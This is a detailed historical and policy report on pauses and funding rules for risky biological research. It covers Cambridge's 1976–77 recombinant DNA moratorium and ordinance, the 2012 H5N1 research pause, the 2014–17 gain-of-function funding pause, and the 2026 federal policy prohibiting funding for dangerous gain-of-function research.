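The first hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its Guidelines. Hundreds of people packed City Hall. They stayed until about 2 a.m., according to Shugart (2026) in *Cambridge Once Fought Harvard's DNA Research. Now There's a Play About It*. In MIT's film of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk*, Vellucci tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet". He meant the scientists' abbreviations, which most people in the room did not know because they were laypeople.

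Mayor Vellucci asked whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated area than in a P3 laboratory in one of the country's most crowded cities. When a Harvard biochemist assured him the work was safe, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, into which the city's sewers overflowed. He also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who lived in Brookline, how he would feel if the laboratory were there. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

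Scientists spoke on both sides. According to Cambridge Day, when asked whether the risk was zero, they answered in terms of probability, which laypeople did not receive well. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that James Watson and Paul Berg wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the research completely. Boston members of Science for the People, who were among the opponents, objected in the group's *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers for both sides.

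Much of this was showmanship, but Vellucci had a serious point. The NIH had worked out how scientists should work inside the laboratory, and he was asking about the people outside it. Scheffler considers this his lasting contribution because it made recombinant DNA a public health matter for the city.

### What the council asked the universities to stop

At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Vellucci had hoped for a two-year halt, according to *From Controversy to Cure*. Science for the People reported soon afterwards that the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Harvard and MIT continued recombinant DNA work that the NIH considered less dangerous.

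The moratorium probably didn't cover all recombinant DNA work, although some later accounts, including Scheffler's, say it did. Science for the People, which wanted everything stopped, complained bitterly about the exemption and had no reason to invent it. The city manager's instructions to the review board that August also concerned only P3 research.

The council's legal authority came from public health law, which had long given Massachusetts cities the power to "remove or prevent" nuisances and causes of sickness. The phrase "good faith" suggests that the council was asking for cooperation without yet using that power. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, also remembers the scientists' pause as voluntary. Still, both universities had good reason to comply because they regularly needed building permits from the city.

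The halt set MIT back more than Harvard, at least at first, because MIT already had a P3 laboratory and Harvard did not yet have the facilities for the suspended experiments.

The council later extended the moratorium by three months, this time unanimously, as Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*. Vellucci planned to propose another extension in January 1977 but held back because he had not seen the board's report. Counting from the July vote, the moratorium formally ended after six months, around 7 January. The council passed its ordinance on 7 February, so the pause lasted seven months if the scientists waited for the law.

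### The residents' review board

The council asked James Sullivan, the city manager, to choose the members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter of 6 August, he explained that he had chosen residents from different walks of life (City of Cambridge, 1976). He had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because he thought the two sides would compete for the neutral votes. He had also rejected a panel of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he thought few of those who knew the subject had an open mind.

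The nine members included a former mayor, a former city councillor, a structural engineer, a nun from a Catholic hospital and a neighbourhood activist. None of them did biological research, but the board knew more about medicine than its reputation suggests. Its first chairman was the city's health commissioner, and its members also included a specialist in infectious diseases and a public health nurse. The board was not entirely neutral, since one member, Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University scholar who later wrote a history of the controversy, was close to Science for the People.

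The members first read the NIH Guidelines and material from both sides. They then met twice a week for about four months and ran the proceedings like a jury trial. Scientists argued for and against the research, and the members cross-examined them. The members could also hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans and take questions from other residents. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation.

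Scheffler writes that the research had to be proven safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have proved that in 1976, and the board considered the hazards uncertain, so it must have asked instead whether precautions could make the risk acceptable.

The board reported to the health commissioner on 21 December, and the council received the findings on 5 January 1977. The board's members agreed unanimously that P3 research could proceed. They left the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering aside, as the organisers of Asilomar had, but insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits alone.

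The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) lists the conditions that the city added to the NIH Guidelines, based on the board's report and a follow-up from the acting health commissioner:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train all its laboratory staff.
- Its biohazards committee had to include technicians and at least one outsider, whom the city would approve, to represent the community.
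- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- Scientists had to check that their bacterial strains were pure and test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics.
- Institutions had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, for instance in their intestines.
- They had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it to the city.

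### How well the board judged the risk

The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board. The evidence that later led the NIH to relax its rules also supported the board's position, and nobody has linked a public health crisis to the research.

The good outcome is weak evidence of the board's good judgement, because approving everything without a hearing would have turned out just as well. The conditions are stronger evidence, because members who asked for antibiotic tests and checks on workers' intestines had understood how an accident might happen and how someone might notice it.

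They also had an easier task than judging a new technology from scratch, because the NIH had already sorted experiments by hazard and the city had asked only about P3 research in Cambridge. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate dealt almost entirely with accidental release and neglected deliberate misuse. The experts at Asilomar had also left out deliberate misuse.

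### The ordinance

The council passed the ordinance 9 to 0. Vellucci had first proposed an amendment to ban the research completely, but it failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The ordinance covered all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, no matter who paid for them, so a private company in Cambridge would face legal limits it could avoid in most other places. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, which was trivial for a university, but the health commissioner could also close their laboratories.

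The city banned any experiment that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. Under the 1976 Guidelines, this ruled out, for example, "shotgun" experiments with DNA from adult primates. If the NIH later moved an experiment to a lower containment level, the city's committee still had to approve the change. David Baltimore, then at MIT, complained to his provost that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. Melvin Chalfen, the new health commissioner, knew of no other place with such prohibitions, but the complaints did not persuade him. He suggested that scientists who lacked safe enough organisms had a motive to create them.

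Enforcement soon weakened. In 1978 the city accidentally repealed the rules when it passed another ordinance, and nobody noticed until a company asked about them in 1980. By then the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could hardly function. The lapse made little difference to Harvard and MIT because they still had to follow the NIH Guidelines.

### Congress does not act

Outside Cambridge, most private laboratories had no binding rules. Government lawyers doubted that the president could impose rules by executive order without a law authorizing them, and in March 1977 a federal committee recommended that Congress pass a law. All 12 bills of 1977 and 1978 failed. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes Watson's long campaign against any legislation, and the new evidence on laboratory bacteria probably also made a law seem less urgent.

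This left state and local governments to regulate companies. According to Cambridge Day, eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research. Those numbers seem to cover only the early laws, because Scheffler counts 90 communities with such rules in Greater Boston alone by 2024. Most of these communities adopted their rules after 1980, when alarm about the science was fading and companies were looking for sites.

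A city had a lot of power over those sites because laboratories needed its permits, sewers and fire service. When a fire alarm went off by mistake at the biotechnology company Biogen, Cambridge firefighters refused to go in because they were afraid of what might be inside. In the mid-1980s, in a case about toxic chemicals, the state's highest court ruled that federal legislation did not override stricter local health rules. But a city's authority ended at its boundary. Harvard biologists who were waiting for their P3 laboratory borrowed bench space at MIT and at Cold Spring Harbor in New York, and a company could choose another town.

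### Did the rules attract companies?

About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits for biological research in Cambridge. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, says Cambridge's experience and oversight were part of its appeal to Biogen. He is defending his own committee's work, but company records partly support his claim.

Biogen began looking for an American site in 1980. One of its investors warned that the Cambridge committee would limit its activities and suggested neighbouring cities. Biogen's scientific advisers replied that the laboratory had to be near Harvard or MIT. An executive admitted that the Cambridge rules were stricter than those elsewhere, but he saw an advantage in a place where "the battle […] has been fought", since other towns might still impose any kind of restriction.

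Biogen then helped the city restore and revise its lapsed ordinance. The company agreed to inspections, health monitoring and fees, but it refused to have its permit reviewed every year, because losing the permit could make a factory worth millions of dollars useless. The council passed the new version 8 to 1 in April 1981, with Vellucci opposed. It required an annual inspection instead of an annual permit review.

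The Genetics Institute, which Mark Ptashne of Harvard had founded, first tried cities without recombinant DNA rules. In Somerville, next to Cambridge, 200 residents came to discuss its plans in early 1981. The city refused a permit and considered a complete ban. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, where residents' protests led the city to adopt an ordinance much like Cambridge's. In 1982 the company moved to Cambridge, partly because it had no room for manufacturing in Boston. Before the vote on its new site, Vellucci privately told the chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company for its jobs and taxes.

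These cases show that companies preferred settled rules to an unpredictable fight, but not that strict rules were better for business than lenient ones. In California, Genentech and Cetus chose towns where they expected less interference, and the San Francisco Bay Area also became a major biotechnology centre. In 1982 *The New York Times* attributed the industry's early growth in California to the state's looser regulation. Even in Massachusetts, two-thirds of the companies in a 1990 survey worried that local rules would be an obstacle.

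The stronger evidence for the claim is that banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had been through the approval process, because local protests could delay an expensive building. The industry's own trade group later urged other Massachusetts towns to copy the ordinance. Its advice makes sense in a region where the public was already suspicious and a town without rules might adopt them halfway through construction. Companies came to the area mainly for the universities, and the ordinance mostly helped Cambridge compete with its neighbours.

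## The bird flu research pause of 2012 and the gain-of-function funding pause of 2014–17

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals. They promised to pause for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped releasing new money for a wider range of experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It planned to end this pause within a year, but took more than three. Each pause led to rules for reviewing such experiments before the government paid for them, but the 2017 rules led to only four reviews in about seven years.

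### The ferret experiments of 2011

H5N1 flu had devastated bird populations and killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from birds. It rarely spread from person to person, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

Two US-funded groups produced altered bird flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists commonly use to study how flu spreads among people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, led the other. Nobody knew whether the viruses would spread the same way in humans.

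According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, Fouchier reported his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. He added to the alarm by calling the result "very bad news" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", as quoted in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

Critics worried about an accidental escape, but at first they worried more that somebody might use the published details to make a weapon. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on research open to misuse, whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish the papers they had received. In December 2011 the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the members did not think the benefits for science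 and public health justified the security risk.

The board could not stop publication. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, it changed its mind and voted unanimously for publishing one paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing the other. Both appeared that year.

### Sixty days that became a year

The researchers announced their pause while the board's first recommendation was still in force. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), the signers would do no research that made highly pathogenic H5N1 viruses more transmissible in mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. They defended their work as safe and important, but said that governments and the public needed time to discuss it.

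The signers, like the biologists who wrote the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, were largely the people who did the experiments, and they could not enforce the pause on anyone else. The pause delayed further experiments but did not cover publication, so both papers came out while it was in force.

The researchers extended the pause when the 60 days ran out in March 2012. In October, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012) argued that some governments had already done the necessary reviews. Those governments disagreed about how much containment was needed. A Dutch commission considered the enhanced level-3 containment at Fouchier's laboratory still adequate, whereas Canada's public health agency had decided that H5N1 viruses able to spread efficiently among people required level 4, the strictest.

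Forty researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. They wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", CIDRAP reported in *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. According to Breindl (2013), in *Post-Discussion, Scientists End Voluntary Avian Flu Moratorium*, they said scientists should not restart the research in countries that had not yet decided the conditions under which it could take place. The pause originally had a fixed end date, but research could now resume in each country once its government had decided those conditions.

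The most important exception was the United States, which the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* calls the largest funder of influenza research. Kawaoka could not yet restart his US-funded studies, according to GBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, issued its rules on 21 February 2013.

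Under these rules, officials above the funding agency had to review any proposed experiment likely to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals through the air. A proposal had to meet seven criteria, including that the virus could evolve naturally and that there was no safer way to answer the question. In August 2013 the department extended the rules to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China.

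### The accidents of 2014

Safety lapses at the government's own laboratories raised the next alarm. According to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, as many as 75 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were exposed to anthrax in June 2014. Laboratory staff had shipped live bacteria that were supposed to be inactivated. A few weeks later, government employees found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, decades after laboratories were supposed to have destroyed or handed over such samples. Officials also disclosed that H5N1 had accidentally contaminated a culture of a mild bird flu.

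None of these accidents involved a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, but they mattered to the flu debate because the laboratories were among the best in the country. Critics pointed out that staff there had lost track of smallpox, and asked what might happen to a flu virus that scientists had adapted to spread through the air.

In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, called for limits on creating potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. Another group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and could be done safely. They doubted that anyone could accurately assess its risks and benefits, because its results are often unexpected.

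### What the government stopped paying for

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced the funding pause. Under its terms, federal agencies would release no new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new federal policy.

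In answers to common questions that November, the U.S. Government (2014) explained that existing work under contracts had stopped, while work under grants was subject to a voluntary pause. It also asked researchers with no federal funding to join the pause. Grant holders who refused to stop risked losing their next instalment, because NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new awards.

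The funding pause covered every influenza virus, even mild seasonal strains, but left out computer modelling, work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus, and tests of natural viruses that were unlikely to make them more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

Each agency applied the definition to its own work. At a November 2014 meeting, recorded in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014), a CDC official said that an internal board had found that the definition covered none of the agency's own projects. The Department of Agriculture's representative said the same of its bird flu research, which used poultry rather than mammals. A White House official knew of no affected projects in the government except about 18 that NIH was examining.

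### The mouse problem and the exemptions

Some of the researchers most affected by the pause had nothing to do with the ferret experiments. In WFDD's *How Tilt Toward Safety Stopped Scientists Virus Research*, Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, said it took him ten seconds to realise that the pause affected most of his laboratory's projects. His group was altering the MERS virus so that it would make mice ill, because scientists needed sick mice to test vaccines and drugs. Mice are mammals, so the experiments fell within the definition, and Baric stopped them when NIH asked him to.

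Baric argued that mice do not sneeze and that adapting the virus to them made it less able to infect human cells. NIH replied that a virus that became more harmful in one mammal might also become more harmful in people. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who supported the pause, was glad that it covered SARS and MERS because both were so close to being pandemic viruses. He worried about an experiment that would enable them to spread easily among people. Baric said he knew of no laboratory attempting one.

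Baric's side quickly won exemptions, though the government kept coronaviruses within the pause. At a public meeting in December 2014, Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the ferret experiments, agreed that ending the pause for coronaviruses would be reasonable. The next day, several scientists learned that NIH had approved their requests to continue the MERS mouse experiments, according to GBH's *NIH Allows Restart of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

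Published counts of the paused projects and exemptions differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) gives 18 paused projects and seven exemptions. NIH director Francis Collins told reporters in December 2017 that there had been 21 paused projects and ten exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. In both counts, 11 projects had no exemption. NIH had warned at the start that its first count of 18 might change as it examined individual experiments, which may explain the difference.

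These are small numbers for an agency of NIH's size, but Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the advisory board that the effect on the few affected laboratories was significant. NIH ordered Fouchier to stop work in October 2014. He asked the government to define the dangerous experiments more clearly so that he could continue the others, and did not request an exemption.

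Researchers often kept their funding but changed the work it paid for. In at least two projects, the money went to other research within the same award. Kawaoka's group used a system that contained no live virus to study the genetic changes that help bird flu viruses multiply in mammals, and postponed testing those changes in actual viruses. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, complained in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that colleagues' work had been in limbo and they had spent a lot of time justifying it.

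### A one-year review that took three

The government expected the advisory board to report after about six months and officials to take another three months to write a policy. The table compares that plan with what happened.

| Step | Planned time from the start | Actual date | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board's final report | 6 months | May 2016 | 19 months |
| White House guidance | 9 months | 9 January 2017 | 27 months |
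| HHS framework, and end of its pause | Under 12 months | 19 December 2017 | 38 months |

Much of the early delay came from the study of risks and benefits, which a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, delivered in April 2016 at about 1,000 pages. NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis, and the National Academies held two public symposia. Fouchier had predicted in 2014 that calculating the risks and benefits would be "close to impossible" and that the decision would still be "a judgment call by someone, somewhere". The final rules partly support his prediction, since they set no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

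The board's report of May 2016 changed how the government would identify dangerous research. The pause had applied to three named kinds of virus. The board proposed extra review for any experiment likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the researchers started with. Some scientists objected that they could not know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that a safety review has to rely on expectations, because it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have been started.

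White House officials adopted most of this in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. They replaced the phrase "gain of function", which had caused confusion, with "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". They also narrowed the rule by exempting all vaccine development and monitoring of natural viruses from extra review. The board had expected most of this work to need no extra review, but wanted it for any study that produced a pathogen with both properties.

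The guidance did not end the pause. Each department first had to set up its own review, and HHS took another 11 months. Its framework listed eight criteria:

- Independent experts had found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justified the potential risks.
- No safer method could answer the question equally well.
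- The researchers and their institution could work safely and respond quickly to accidents.
- They would communicate the results responsibly.
- The form of funding allowed continuing federal oversight.
- The research was ethically justifiable.

NIH lifted the pause with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) on the day the framework came out. No other department wrote its own framework, so, as Epstein points out, the 2014 pause remained in effect for all of them. This made little practical difference, because only HHS was known to fund such experiments.

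### Four reviews

There was no rush to resume postponed experiments when the pause ended, and only two of the 11 projects without an exemption went through the new review. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* suggested at the time that the decision might come too late for some researchers because their work was out of date. Other researchers may have stayed with the safer work they had switched to, or their projects may have fallen outside the new definition, as work on a virus adapted only to mice probably would.

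By 2025, according to the record that HHS publishes, its review group had examined four projects.

| Referred | Subject | Finding on the enhanced-pathogen work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Only the other work funded |
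| 2024 | Not disclosed | Not acceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

The two projects from 2018 had passed scientific review in 2013 but then lost permission to do the riskier experiments. The agency released the money for those experiments in 2019, so the pause lasted at least four years for these researchers.

### A real rule or a narrow one

In his statement, Collins presented the framework as the successful result of the pause, describing it as formalising "robust oversight" after a long public process (NIH, 2017). When the ferret papers reached the journals in 2011, the United States had no general policy on experiments that might create a pandemic pathogen, and the advisory board saw the research only after it was finished. From 2017, officials outside the funding agency were supposed to examine such work before it began, and they twice refused approval. Even Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard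 epidemiologist who had long opposed these experiments, called the framework "a small step forward".

The pause was only partly responsible for the new policy, because the 2013 rules for H5N1 already included review above the funding agency and most of the same criteria. Collins told reporters that the new policy was "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change. But the earlier rules applied to only two bird flu strains. The pause gave officials a reason to write broader rules, since funding stayed frozen until they did.

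Critics considered the criteria too easy to satisfy. Lipsitch cited the criterion about safer methods. If a virologist asks whether a particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal always passes. He thought the answer was of little use anyway, because every strain in nature is different. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that no criterion explicitly required the benefits to outweigh the risks.

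Supporters of the research replied that such questions were worth answering. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the advisory board, said that evolution would produce more dangerous flu strains anyway and that scientists had to stay ahead. A proposal that passed the safer-methods test still had to satisfy the other criteria, and the refusals of 2019 and 2024 show that approval was not automatic. However, Epstein noticed a weakness in the department's wording. The White House wanted every criterion met, but HHS promised only to "consider" them. A proposal that failed one criterion might therefore be approved for its strength on another, though nobody outside the department knows whether this ever happened.

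Outsiders had trouble checking even basic facts about the reviews. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service described the 2019 project as approved with extra safety measures, but according to the department's own record, the project's enhanced-pathogen work was not acceptable as proposed. The Congressional Research Service also found no public figures on how many researchers had withdrawn a proposal once the review began. Inglesby had foreseen this problem and wanted the agencies to publish their experience with the framework. He would also have preferred to see it working before the pause ended.

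Some of the secrecy exists because the department does not release proposals that it declines to fund, and because a detailed account of a rejected experiment could be dangerous. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the advisory board, had the opposite worry, that the framework included too little about which results should be withheld from the public.

The small number of reviews is harder to defend. Epstein, who took part in the board's 2014 meeting as a government representative, reports that it surprised people who had helped write the policy. He cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same place, but the answers still suggest that dozens of institutions did such research. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition,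 or most of the research was escaping review.

Defenders can answer that the White House deliberately kept the definition narrow to avoid holding up research that needed no extra scrutiny. A wide definition had held up mouse experiments in 2014. Researchers may also have stopped proposing the riskiest work because they expected a refusal, in which case the small number of reviews would be a sign of success.

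The main weakness of the framework was that NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the department, so projects they did not refer received no independent review under the framework. The best-known dispute, over coronavirus research that NIH funded in Wuhan, was about one of these projects. The four published cases therefore cannot show whether the definition was sensibly narrow or the staff applied it too loosely. Someone outside NIH would have to examine the proposals it funded without a referral to find out.

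## Research funding as the means of enforcement, from the 1976 guidelines to the 2026 funding ban

A government can stop some of the research it funds by attaching conditions to the money. NIH has controlled recombinant DNA research this way since 1976. In July 2026 the US government used the same method to prohibit federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The method is fast and needs no new law, but anyone who can do without the money can ignore the conditions, and that includes most companies that train frontier AI models.

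### How a grant enforces a rule

A university that accepts a federal grant agrees to its terms, which include following the NIH Guidelines (NIH, 2026). A scientist who breaks the Guidelines therefore breaks an agreement rather than a law, and NIH can respond by withholding the next payment.

Universities do most of the checking themselves. Each must set up a biosafety committee, register it with NIH, and report significant violations and accidents within 30 days. A university has good reason to be strict, because one scientist's carelessness can put colleagues' grants at risk too. NIH may suspend or end its funding for other recombinant DNA research at the same institution, or insist on approving each project in advance.

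NIH could issue the Guidelines without a new law because Congress had already authorised it to award grants and set their terms. Bills to regulate private laboratories failed, and companies that paid for their own experiments were not bound by grant terms, so NIH could only invite them to take part. From 1980, companies could voluntarily submit their plans to NIH for review, and NIH offered to protect their trade secrets. Most companies cooperated, but NIH could penalise one that refused only if it also wanted federal money.

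### Two breaches of the Guidelines

The race to clone the insulin gene led to an early violation of the guidelines. In early 1977, a group at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid called pBR322 to put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. NIH had to certify such a plasmid, known as a cloning vector, before scientists could use it in these experiments. Its advisory committee had approved pBR322, but NIH had not yet certified it. The scientists destroyed the bacteria and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid.

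The public learned of the breach that September from a report in *Science*, and a Senate subcommittee questioned scientists about it in November. NIH had certified pBR322 by then, so the early use probably added little danger. But the case showed how much NIH depended on scientists to report themselves, because no inspector would have noticed which plasmid they used.

Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, broke the rules more seriously. In July 1980 he tried to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed it to DNA containing a working version of their faulty gene, and put it back. His university's committee on human experiments had not approved the trial, and he used recombinant DNA without the permission that the Guidelines required. After an investigation,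 Cline lost NIH grants and resigned as head of his division.

NIH had no authority over hospitals in Israel or Italy, but it could punish Cline because he needed American grants for his other research. It punished him only after he had treated both patients. A doctor with a private fortune, or one paid by a foreign government, would have had much less to lose.

### The 2024 policy and the suspensions of 2025

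In 2024 the Biden administration replaced the 2017 review framework. The new policy merged that framework with older rules for research that could be misused, according to NIH, and covered more pathogens and more experiments. It also prohibited federal funding for both of its research categories in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela (West and Bohn, 2025, *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*).

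The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Two days later, sooner than a legislature could normally have acted, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work and dropped its plans to carry out the 2024 policy (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025).

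In June, NIH began to stop existing projects. It would terminate those conducted by foreign entities in countries of concern or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the rest. A University of Maine notice quotes NIH as including "unfunded collaborations/projects", so the order also covered some work that NIH was not paying for. In July, NIH announced that it was suspending funding for 40 experiments, according to Reason (2025), about twice the number of projects affected by the 2014 funding pause.

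Opponents of the research disagreed about the executive order. Richard Ebright, who had criticised the 2017 framework, called it a "major step". Others were disappointed that it did not ban the funding immediately, as an earlier draft reportedly would have. Some also objected to Jeffery Taubenberger, a longtime supporter of gain-of-function research, leading the NIH institute for infectious diseases.

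Officials had 120 days to write the replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months. Under the executive order, the suspension was to last until the new policy was ready, so the delay prolonged it. The 2014 pause had overrun in the same way.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July and came out on 28 July. It lists seven outcomes that federally funded researchers must not pursue:

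- making a biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin, more harmful
- weakening the immune response to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

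An experiment counts as dangerous if it is intended to produce one of these outcomes, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". An outbreak that overwhelmed hospitals would qualify, as would a crop disease that closed export markets. The 2014 pause covered only three kinds of virus.

| Type of research | Federal funding |
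|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if an independent board finds that it is not the prohibited kind |
| Life sciences research in a country of concern, or abroad with an institution or person of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after the agency assesses the threat and the institution |
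| Purely computational research | Allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern |

Research is "potentially" dangerous if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". The scientist and a committee at the university must then show how they will change the experiment to prevent that outcome. A single board of officials and specialists reviews these plans for every federal agency, normally within 90 days. In a declared emergency or a case critical to national security, an agency can ask for an answer within 30 days.

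This review is stricter than the one it replaced. Under the 2017 framework, officials could approve an experiment that was likely to produce a more dangerous pathogen if they thought the benefits justified the risk. Under the new policy, the board must recommend against any project that meets the definition of dangerous research.

A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited work. Proteins in known organisms consist almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and the sugars in their DNA are "right-handed". A mirror organism would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Nobody has made one, but in December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, because these defences recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules.

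The government has therefore prohibited funding for an experiment that nobody can yet do. This is much easier than stopping an established field, because no laboratory has to give up its main line of work. But the footnote does not define a mirror organism or specify how close a project may come to making one. The rule does not seem to cover mirror-image proteins for use as drugs. Assembling a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be harder to classify.

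### Foreign research

The new policy extends the 2024 ban on funding foreign work from two risky categories of research to all life sciences research in the seven listed countries, if officials include those countries on the list they are to publish. It also applies to particular institutions and people elsewhere.

NIH had already cut its foreign funding. The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad* reports that an average of 2,040 NIH grants a year went to projects carried out partly abroad from 2022 to 2024, and that the number fell by 38 percent in 2025 and 2026. Most of the affected research had nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. One Italian engineer, for example, lost time on a device for delivering drugs into arthritic joints.

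A funder can easily stop payments to a foreign laboratory, but finding out what happened there is much harder. After the Covid-19 pandemic, the Wuhan Institute of Virology refused to cooperate with its American research partner, and investigators could not obtain records of work that NIH had funded. By then NIH could threaten only to withhold money, which was not enough to get the records.

### Penalties and privately funded research

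Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls into either gain-of-function category, and a designated official at the university must certify the application. The review board can check up to 25 percent of the "no" answers each year. This partly corrects the 2017 framework's reliance on NIH staff to refer projects, but the scientist still makes the first judgement.

If an experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous, the scientist has to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. An agency can punish violations by withdrawing current funding and excluding the scientist or the institution from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The agency may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's. A large medical school would lose far more from five years without federal grants than it could gain from any one experiment.

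A false statement could also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026). The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from people who obtain its money dishonestly. Grant agreements must now state that compliance with the policy affects the government's decision to pay, which would make such a case easier to bring.

Under the policy, the government also uses federal grants to find out about privately funded research. Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must examine all its life sciences research and report privately funded gain-of-function work every year. The government "strongly" encourages these institutions to stop dangerous projects but does not clearly require them to. It only encourages institutions with no federal funding to set up similar oversight, but warns that failing to do so could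 count against a later funding application.

The government acknowledges this limit in the policy's first footnote, noting that a new law would be needed to stop all such research by American organisations. The bills before Congress would not necessarily close the gap, because they too rely on federal funding. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, one bill from February 2025 would deny federal grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function research, and two from March would create an independent board to approve federal funding. A Senate committee reported one of the March bills, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), to the full Senate in September 2025.

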